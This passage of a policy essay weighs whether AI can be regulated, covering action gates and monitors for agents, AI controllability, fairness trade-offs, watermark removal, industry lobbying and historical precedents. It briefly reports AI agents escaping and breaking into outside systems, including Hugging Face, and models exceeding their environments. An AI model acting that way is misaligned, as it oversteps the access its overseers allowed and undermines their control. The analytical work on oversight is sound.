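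Antivirus companies have done roughly that. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) ran 20 products against 10,000 recent malicious files in March, and on average they stopped 99.79%. The best product missed two files and the worst missed 91. Each product also raised between 2 and 54 false alarms on clean files. The malicious files were common threats already in circulation, so the results are weaker evidence of how well a product would stop a new attack designed to evade it.

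Rice's theorem is also about predicting what a program will do, but a monitor can block a forbidden action when the program attempts it, without predicting anything. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, sees no theoretical reason why such monitors could not be perfect. The difficulty is defining harmful behaviour so that the monitor does not also block useful work.

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents. McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, cites Rice's theorem to argue that filters and training cannot fully control what agents do. He would make each agent submit every intended action, such as sending an email or changing a database, to a gate that checks whether the agent has permission. The theorem does not apply to this check because the gate inspects a request instead of predicting what a program will do. But an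 agent with permission to send emails could still send a harmful one. McCann accepts that several layers of imperfect filters can be safe enough for many uses.

### Is "safer" enough?

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He concludes that people can hope at best for "Safer AI". He argues that this would not be enough, because where human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

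The comparison with antivirus software is weak here, as he would point out, because people can usually restore an infected computer but could not restore humanity. Small risks also add up. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 9.5% over a century.

Partial safety still makes a large difference, even to the risk of extinction. A 1% yearly risk comes to about 63% over a century, and cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% would lower that to about 9.5%. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a moral and political judgement. If it is not, the natural conclusion is that nobody should build such a system. Undecidability does not prevent a ban, because an inspector can enforce a cap on training compute by counting operations, without predicting what the finished model would do.

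In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) reply that the theorem concerns arbitrary AI systems, whereas developers can choose what to build. They could assemble a system from parts with proven properties and make it stop after a fixed number of steps. In principle someone could then test its response to every possible input, although an input of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values. It would take less computation to check each output as it appears and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default. Melo and colleagues admit that the hard part is writing the function that judges the outputs.

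Alfonseca and his co-authors had already rejected such restrictions. Formal verification, proving that a program meets its specification, works only for narrow classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that an AI meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so limited. The two sides therefore agree about the theorem but disagree about whether a restricted system would be useful enough. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Rice's theorem does not establish that claim, because a safe design can exist even if no procedure recognises all safe designs.

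### Fairness measures that conflict

Other theorems show that seemingly compatible requirements can contradict each other. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to rate black defendants high risk as white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

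Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both statements could be true, because four quantities are tied together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it rates low risk.

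Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second. The designers could equalise these false-positive rates only by letting the groups differ in positive predictive value (the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend) or in false-negative rate (the share of reoffenders who are not rated high-risk).

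*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about scores that express a probability. It considers three conditions: a given score means the same probability of reoffending in both groups, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders do too. All three can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. The proof applies to human judges as well as software, so it doesn't show that AI is especially difficult to govern.

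When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, nobody could obey a law that demanded exact equality on every measure. A tool could still meet a law that chose one measure, but legislators would have to decide which measure has the worse drawback. If the law requires equal PPV, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate are more likely to be wrongly rated high-risk. If it requires equal error rates, the same rating means a different risk in each group, which gives judges a reason to treat the groups differently.

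They can also allow a margin. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With the PPV and FNR used in the table, the false-positive rates would be about 21% and 13%. If the law tolerated gaps of up to five percentage points on each measure, a tool with PPVs of 0.82 for black defendants and 0.78 for white defendants could comply, because its false-positive rates would be about 18% and 14%. A less accurate tool or a larger difference in base rates would make this harder. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues experimented with five real datasets and found that many models could meet three supposedly incompatible measures within a small margin.

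### Watermarks that people can remove

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's output so that software can recognise the output later. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the output much worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if an attacker can both judge the quality of an output and make small changes that often preserve that quality and can add up to a very different output. They argue that attackers can usually do both, and that this will get easier as models improve. Their experiments removed several existing text and image watermarks with little loss of quality.

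The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which only have to survive specified changes such as copying or light editing. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, found an exact limit for one family of cryptographic watermarks. If the watermark consists of bits and an attacker alters each bit independently, no scheme stays reliable once more than half of the bits have changed. They also constructed schemes that work for any fraction below half.

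A labelling law can therefore require developers to mark what their models produce, and officials can check compliance by sampling the output. If the assumptions of Zhang and his co-authors hold, no developer could comply with a law that required marks nobody can remove. Weak marks help when people have little reason to remove them. For example, developers can use weak marks to keep AI-generated text out of training data, and such marks also make cheating on an essay less convenient.

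Watermarks will not stop a determined forger, so a platform can't treat a missing mark as evidence that a human made something. If legislators mainly want to stop a foreign government from spreading fake videos, a watermarking rule will probably disappoint them even if every developer obeys it.

### Rules that evidence can settle

Pérez-Acle advises people who want checkable rules to write them so that an observable action by the program shows compliance. A record can show that a program obtained a signed approval before acting, for example, but no finite record can show that it will never do something.

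Legislators can apply the same advice to companies. An inspector can confirm from documents that a developer tested a model for specified dangers and filed the results before release, but nobody can confirm in advance that the model will never help anyone commit a crime. If it does, a court can punish the developer afterward. A company can also file all the documents and still release a dangerous model if its tests were poor.

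## Is the political opposition too strong?

Even if inspectors can easily check compliance with a rule, a legislature has to pass it first, and many people expect AI companies to prevent that. The companies are rich, and governments depend on them for economic growth and defence. On this view, legislators will block any rule that would really reduce the risks, or weaken it until the companies no longer object.

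This is an argument about what legislators will do, so it can describe a real obstacle for a campaigner without excusing Congress.

### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of voters

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups often defeat large ones. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $200 million a year each and would benefit 300 million people by $10 a year each. Each company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon campaigning for $10. The rule may therefore fail even though its total benefits are three times its costs.

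Companies can also shape a rule after it passes. George Stigler, another economist, argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation designed for their own benefit, a pattern now called regulatory capture. Officials rely on companies for technical information and may hope to work for them later. A large company may even welcome an expensive rule if smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

Dependence on the AI industry strengthens both effects. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Investors depend on the industry too. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections. A legislator who expects a rule to reduce voters' pensions has a reason to hesitate, and that reason gets stronger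 as AI companies become a larger part of the economy.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Some of the industry's leaders tried to influence who would sit in the new Congress by funding Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates). The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors.

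Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) explains that the network copied the cryptocurrency industry. Crypto super PACs spent heavily in 2024 to reward allies in both parties and punish critics, and the next year Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes much of these groups' power to legislators' fear of them. A super PAC can therefore influence a legislator without spending anything in her race.

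AI money also went to a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, more than 40% of it on a single race in New York City. In that race, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on frontier models, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

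An article posted by Rep. Lieu's office counted 25 winners among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed in the primaries. But super PACs can raise their success rate by supporting favourites. White calculates that candidates backed by Fairshake, the main crypto network, won all 74 races in which they were favoured but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its most in any competitive race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost in November. AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races that election cycle. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

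It is less clear from the results that voters want AI models regulated. Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, but someone who opposes a data centre because of noise or electricity prices may have no opinion about safety tests. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump can still veto their bills, and they can't override a veto without Republican votes.

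### The campaign against state laws

With no comprehensive federal law on AI, the industry's main political aim has been pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Supporters say that companies cannot reasonably follow 50 different sets of rules. The table shows the main attempts at pre-emption since 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes several of them.

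| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House passes a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | The Senate removes it in July by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Republicans consider adding pre-emption to a defence bill | They leave it out |
| December 2025 | Trump orders a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatens some states' broadband funding | State laws remain unless a court or legislature removes them |
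| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law |
| June 2026 | A draft of the Great American AI Act includes a three-year freeze on some state laws | 203 state legislators object |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes to declare that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties for developers in three areas | One sponsor wants stricter state laws to survive |

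The industry failed to get a pre-emption statute even with the president's support. NOTUS attributes the two defeats in 2025 to opposition from both parties. Many Republicans, for example, want their own states to be able to protect children. Jung (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, concludes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that pre-emption will require a bipartisan compromise.

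But the campaign has weakened state laws even without a federal statute. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued to block it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes pre-emption, complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements."

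In Utah a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed that large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. His bill passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia won 69.5% of the vote against a sitting senator in a Republican primary. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not keep him from winning, though voters may have chosen him for other reasons.

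California, New York and Illinois have all adopted rules for frontier models despite pressure from AI companies, which have been more successful at weakening laws than at preventing them. The rules are modest, partly because of lobbying. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill before signing SB 53, and New York cut the maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act from $10 million to $1 million.

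The federal bills have also become stricter. The FRONTIER Act would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, and would let the government order restrictions on a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Violating such an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill's Democratic co-sponsor. In November Trahan proposed that states keep any law more protective than the federal one. The industry had asked for a ban on state rules in 2025, but the leading proposal 18 months later would add federal rules and might leave the strictest state rules in place. It has not passed. Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

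### The Hugging Face break-in and the White House accord

People who think regulation is politically impossible often add that only a disaster could change this. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, which partly tested that claim.

Similar disclosures followed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta reported a test in which a model went beyond its environment. In late September the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

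Demands for new policy came quickly, including the AI employees' statement in July and the chief executives' calls for a slower pace in September. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quotes the US vice-president on the industry's new attitude.

Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

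1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

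The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation in response to an alarming series of safety failures. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

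The accord supports the pessimists, since even a serious incident produced only promises that nobody can enforce in court. But it may also make later regulation easier. According to its text, the measures might eventually become law, and companies that have promised outside audits and board oversight will have trouble arguing that these are unworkable. Legislators could turn the four layers into legal duties and add penalties.

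Larger disasters have overcome industry opposition before. In 1933 a US senator introduced a bill to strengthen the federal law on food and drugs. Makers of patent medicines and their allies helped stall it for years. Then in the autumn of 1937 a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, many of them children. In June 1938 Congress passed a law that required companies to show a new drug was safe before selling it. The Hugging Face incident killed nobody, which may be one reason the response was weaker.

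The drug law also passed quickly because a bill was ready. Legislators who draft AI rules that cannot pass today may therefore be doing useful work.

### What voters want, and what they think others want

Polls suggest that most Americans would support stricter rules. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of respondents were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more concerned that it would go too far.

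Gallup asked a more demanding question that spring. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. 80% preferred to keep the rules and 9% preferred speed. The question is better than many because it includes a downside to the rules, but most people don't feel the effects of slower AI progress. A question that mentioned higher prices or a Chinese lead might have produced a smaller majority.

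These polls predate the events of 2026, and they measure what people prefer but not how much they care. A legislator may lose nothing by ignoring 80% of the public on a subject that decides few votes, which is how Olson's small groups win. But how much voters care can change faster than their opinions, and the anger about data centres shows that they can come to care about AI when it affects them directly.

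People may also underestimate how much support there is. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of these, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that 43% of people in their country would do so.

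Respondents didn't have to pay anything when they said yes, so fewer than 69% might actually pay. When asked about others, some may also have guessed how many would pay rather than how many would say yes. But even if people underestimate support by less than the survey suggests, the mistake matters, because Andre and his co-authors found that people were more willing to contribute if they thought others were willing too. Underestimating support can reduce it, much as expecting a race gives a developer a reason to start one.

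Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI regulation. The Fox News and CBS News polls found that people doubt the government, which is different from doubting their fellow citizens. A pollster could measure the gap by asking people whether they support a particular rule, such as mandatory outside testing, and then what share of the public they think supports it. Asking legislators the second question would be even more useful. If they guessed 50% and actual support was 80%, some of the political opposition would rest on a mistake that publishing the result could correct.

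### If rules are futile, why fight them?

The AI industry's lobbying is evidence against the claim that companies can easily evade regulation. A company has no reason to spend millions of dollars to defeat a rule that would have no effect, so one explanation for the spending is that the rule would work. A developer that expected to escape it by moving abroad or hiding its training runs could let it pass and save the money.

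Another explanation is that the rule would cost companies money without making anyone safer, as with an expensive audit that produces paperwork but finds nothing. In that case, a company could sincerely believe that regulation is futile and still fight it.

We cannot tell from the amounts spent whether the opposition is too strong. Suppose donors pay $100 million to raise their chance of defeating a rule by ten percentage points. The spending is worthwhile if the rule would cost them more than $1 billion. OpenAI alone was reportedly seeking funds in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A $1 billion loss would be less than 0.1% of that, so even a mild rule could justify the spending.

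The industry's demands are more informative. Its supporters object to a patchwork of state rules. *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, an article republished by BusinessGhana, quotes a spokesman for the Leading the Future network, who says the patchwork will "slow us in the race against China". If inconsistency were the only problem, a single strict federal law would solve it. But Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's advocacy arm, supports pre-empting state rules even without new federal protections. He argues that existing laws on fraud and product liability are enough and that courts can deal with harms afterwards.

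That position would be more convincing if the industry accepted liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), the White House plan that the technology industry praised in March would also shield developers from lawsuits. Liability costs a careful developer relatively little if its models do no harm, although the developer might still have to defend itself against baseless claims. Opposition to both advance rules and lawsuits suggests that at least some companies expect regulation to constrain them, not just to create pointless paperwork.

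Spending in support of regulation is ambiguous too. Anthropic has funded a group that supports stronger safeguards, which suggests that it thinks they would reduce risk. A critic could cite Stigler's argument that a leading company gains from rules its smaller rivals can't afford, but the revenue thresholds in state laws weaken this objection because they place the heaviest duties on companies like Anthropic. In either case, a company's position on a rule shows how it expects the rule to affect the company. Judging whether the rule would prevent harm requires separate evidence.

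### How long does "politically impossible" last?

Congress is very unlikely to pass a strict licensing law while Trump can veto it, and a small state that depends on federal money may be unable to resist pressure from the White House. A disclosure law with outside audits is much more plausible in 2027, because a bipartisan bill already exists and the largest developers have promised similar measures.

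Judgements about the strength of political opposition can go out of date within months. The House passed the moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, and 40 days later only one senator voted to keep it. Trump opposed new rules throughout 2026, yet his government held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI that year. Governments can also retreat from regulation, as when Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office and Colorado weakened its AI law before most of it had taken effect.

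A forecast of political opposition therefore needs a date and a named legislature even more than the other intractability arguments do. An election or an accident may change the number of votes for a bill, though it won't change the number of operations a chip can perform. The industry's influence could still become more lasting if governments come to depend on AI for services they cannot run without it. Waiting for a better political moment would then be risky, since opposition that legislators could overcome in 2027 might be much harder to overcome in 2035.

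## How often have predictions of ungovernable technology been right?

People were calling technologies uncontrollable long before AI. The more often those predictions came true, the more weight similar predictions about AI deserve. Working out how often they did would require a list of predictions written before the outcome was known, each naming a goal, an actor and a date. Nobody appears to have compiled one. The available evidence consists of famous cases, which writers usually pick to support a point, and a few systematic studies of related questions, such as what regulations cost and whether treaties work.

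### Kennedy's nuclear forecast

On 21 March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban treaty. Kennedy (1963, *The President's News Conference*) replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might face a world with as many as 25 nuclear powers. By the end of 1975, five countries had declared arsenals, India had tested a device and Israel had probably built some bombs. Today there are nine nuclear powers.

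Kennedy's numbers applied only if the negotiations failed ("unless we are successful"), so his prediction was not the clear failure it appears to be. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, replaces those words with an ellipsis when quoting the sentence. The negotiators then had some success. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, followed in 1968. Kennedy may have been right about what would have happened if the negotiations had failed.

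The nuclear case counts more clearly against people who thought the weapons would inevitably spread. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes that governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so at least 70% of those programmes did not lead to a lasting arsenal.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to treaties. Some governments gave up trying to build nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend them, and others because the weapons were expensive. Five countries have joined the original four nuclear powers despite the treaties, so anyone who said in 1963 that no agreement would stop every determined government was right.

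### Vinyl chloride, cotton dust and lead

In early 1974 an American chemical company disclosed that several of its workers had died of a rare liver cancer after working with vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. That October the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted exposure from 500 parts per million to 1. The industry and OSHA's own consultant both said this was infeasible. One forecast was that up to 2.2 million people would lose their jobs. Public Citizen's *It's an Outrage* (2013) lists it among failed predictions of job losses.

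The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report to the US Congress, compared these forecasts with what happened. The main industries complied within 18 months. The consultant had predicted costs of about $1 billion, but companies spent $228 million to $278 million. Within a year of the rule, one company was selling a new process that improved PVC production and reduced exposure.

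Some of the industry's most quoted statements were about a stricter proposal than the limit OSHA adopted. For example, the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes* includes a statement by a Hooker Chemical representative that the company could not operate under a limit of "no detectable level". OSHA settled on 1 part per million, so his claim was never tested.

The same report to Congress describes two other OSHA rules from 1978. One set a new limit on cotton dust in textile mills, which the mills met for about $83 million a year, less than a third of the $280 million that OSHA had forecast. The lower cost was partly luck, because foreign competition was already pushing the mills to buy modern machinery, which also produced less dust.

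OSHA's other rule went badly. It cut the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre and gave smelters that recycle lead five years to comply. In 1994 most of those plants still exceeded even the old limit. They had relied on respirators and better hygiene, and fewer workers had dangerous levels of lead in their blood than before. The outcome doesn't show whether critics were right to doubt that smelters could clean the air to the new standard, because few companies had invested as much as OSHA expected.

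### Do regulations usually cost less than forecast?

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecast and actual costs for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and safety at work. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. For the other 11, it was about right or impossible to judge. If wrong forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that at least 14 of the 17 would be too high is less than 1%.

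But a rule can be cheap because it achieves little. OSHA's 1976 limits on emissions from coke ovens cost far less than expected, mainly because many companies did not fully comply. Harrington and colleagues found that the two main federal agencies overestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they underestimated it. The forecasts were consistently too high only for rules based on economic incentives, such as tradable emission permits.

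The sample is also small and unrepresentative. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson consulted more than 50 experts and found only 25 suitable rules, as they explain in an earlier version, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999). Eight of these rules used economic incentives, which few rules do. The researchers examined only regulators' forecasts, so the results don't show how much industries exaggerate. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits in a later set of 34 comparisons.

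These studies give some reason to discount both claims that a rule would be ruinously expensive and claims about how much good it would do. Supporters of the Clean Air Act of 1970 thought the United States could meet its air quality standards within a decade, but nearly 30 years later it still had not met them.

Forecasts sometimes go wrong because people adapt. In the 1970s American officials considered a limit on residues of hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, in cattle. One estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Once the limit was official, farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three cows.

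### The ozone layer

Adaptation on a much larger scale helped save the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. Manufacturers called the theory unproven and said many uses of CFCs had no good substitute. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The parties later agreed to stop using CFCs almost entirely, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. The world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals the protocol controls.

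The manufacturers' claim about substitutes was partly true when they made it. According to the 1999 paper by Harrington and colleagues, nobody could make the refrigerant HFC-134a commercially in 1986, but most new American car air conditioners used it from 1991. The claim failed as a forecast because it assumed companies would not develop substitutes even if governments created a market for them. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, held patents on several substitutes and may have expected to gain from the phase-out.

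AI so far has no equivalent of the substitutes that let companies give up CFCs and still sell refrigerators. A developer that gives up its most capable model has only a less capable one to sell.

### Alcohol and music

Some predictions of failure came true. The US Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks from January 1920. Former president William Howard Taft had warned that this would hand the trade to criminals. Smugglers and illegal distillers did take over the trade, and they bribed many of the officials who were supposed to stop them. The states ratified the repeal in December 1933.

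Prohibition did reduce drinking. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to between 60% and 70%. The sceptics were right that the government could not abolish the trade or keep the law popular, but wrong if they said that the ban would have no effect on drinking.

Record companies had a similar experience with music. Napster, a service that let people copy songs from each other's computers, started in 1999. The companies sued, and it shut down in 2001, but its users moved to other services. In 2002 four Microsoft engineers predicted that file sharing would continue regardless of the law, and that sellers would have to compete with it on price and convenience. The American record industry then took legal action against about 35,000 people before abandoning the campaign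 in 2008. Its revenue fell by about half between 1999 and the mid-2010s, then recovered as listeners subscribed to cheap streaming services.

Both laws had to change the behaviour of millions of people who wanted the product, could get it with simple equipment and had no reason to report each other. US controls on encryption failed in much the same conditions. The record companies could shut down Napster because, like a leading AI developer, it was a single company with an address. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, a government that wants them back is in the same position as the record companies after Napster closed.

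### Do treaties usually fail?

The largest body of evidence is about treaties. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise a study that they and their colleagues published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2022. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

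Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. Some were associated with harm. For example, child labour increased in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

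Outside trade and finance, the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help was enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. If the same is true of AI, inspectors will achieve little unless governments punish the violations they find. But enforcement may have caused only part of the apparent benefit, because governments are more willing to accept penalties when they already intend to comply.

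An average can also hide a few successes. If two treaties in ten halve a problem and the other eight do nothing, the average reduction is 10%, which may be too small to detect in noisy data. The Montreal Protocol was a great success even though environmental treaties as a group show no clear effect. Some treaties are also hard to study. Nearly every country has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so researchers have hardly any non-members for comparison.

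The study is a poor guide to an agreement between the United States and China because it left out treaties between only two countries, such as the INF Treaty and START, whose inspections worked well for years. Among the treaties it covered, those negotiated by fewer countries tended to have larger effects.

Finally, many governments sign agreements and then do little, so the results are more useful for predicting what an ordinary AI treaty would do than for judging what one could do if its members were serious.

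### Vague fears and fast change

The economist Robin Hanson argues that regulation works best when it responds to concrete examples of harm and when technology and society are stable. It works badly when legislators act on broad, vague fears, or when large changes are possible, because regulation tends to block change. He thinks AI regulation looks bad by both criteria.

Hanson adds that AI of a given power gets cheaper every year, so a regulator controlling it would have to cover more and more companies and countries. He says it would eventually need something like a world government.

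Vinyl chloride fits Hanson's rule well, since workers had already died and the industry was mature. The ozone case fits less well, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments before the Asilomar meeting were also worried about harm that nobody had seen, in a field that was changing quickly. But their pause was short and voluntary, and Hanson is mainly worried about regulation that would last for decades.

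His first criterion also counts less against some AI rules than it once did. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, legislators who want to prevent AI systems from hacking have had a concrete example. They have no example of an AI system permanently escaping human control, and if that happened, it would be too late to regulate.

### Technologies that nobody built

Maas looks for technologies that people could have developed but did not. His cases include "death dust", a radiological weapon that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. In England, people delayed building mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

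The research group AI Impacts has collected similar cases, which it calls resisted technological temptations. They include nuclear power, geoengineering and genetically modified humans. US regulators approved no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012. The group also considers biological weapons, but acknowledges that the Soviet Union kept making them after signing the treaty against them.

Maas points out that people tend to forget such cases. Weapons that never got past the design stage are much less well known than the atomic bomb. Historians may also assume that a project was never viable when its sponsors gave it up because of the risks. Both mistakes make restraint look rarer than it was.

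Lists of restrained technologies can mislead in the opposite direction, since some entries may have been abandoned only because they were unprofitable or did not work. Maas includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as dangerous. American nuclear power is a mixed case. Safety rules raised the cost of reactors, but electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and only the first of these counts as restraint.

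An invented example shows how much these two errors could matter. Suppose governments tried to restrain 40 tempting technologies and succeeded with 20, a true success rate of 50%. If people remember all the failures but only a quarter of the successes, they will count 5 successes out of 25, or 20%. If a researcher then adds 30 technologies that nobody really wanted and counts them as successes, the total becomes 35 out of 55, or 64%. Nobody knows how large either error is in the real lists.

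Maas does not expect restraint on AI to be easy. He says governments and companies found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to build and had no profitable uses along the way, belonged to a single institution, or were disliked by the public. When he wrote in 2022, AI had these features weakly or not at all. Public dislike has grown since then, as the votes against data centres show, but AI has also become far more profitable.

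### Extending a curve

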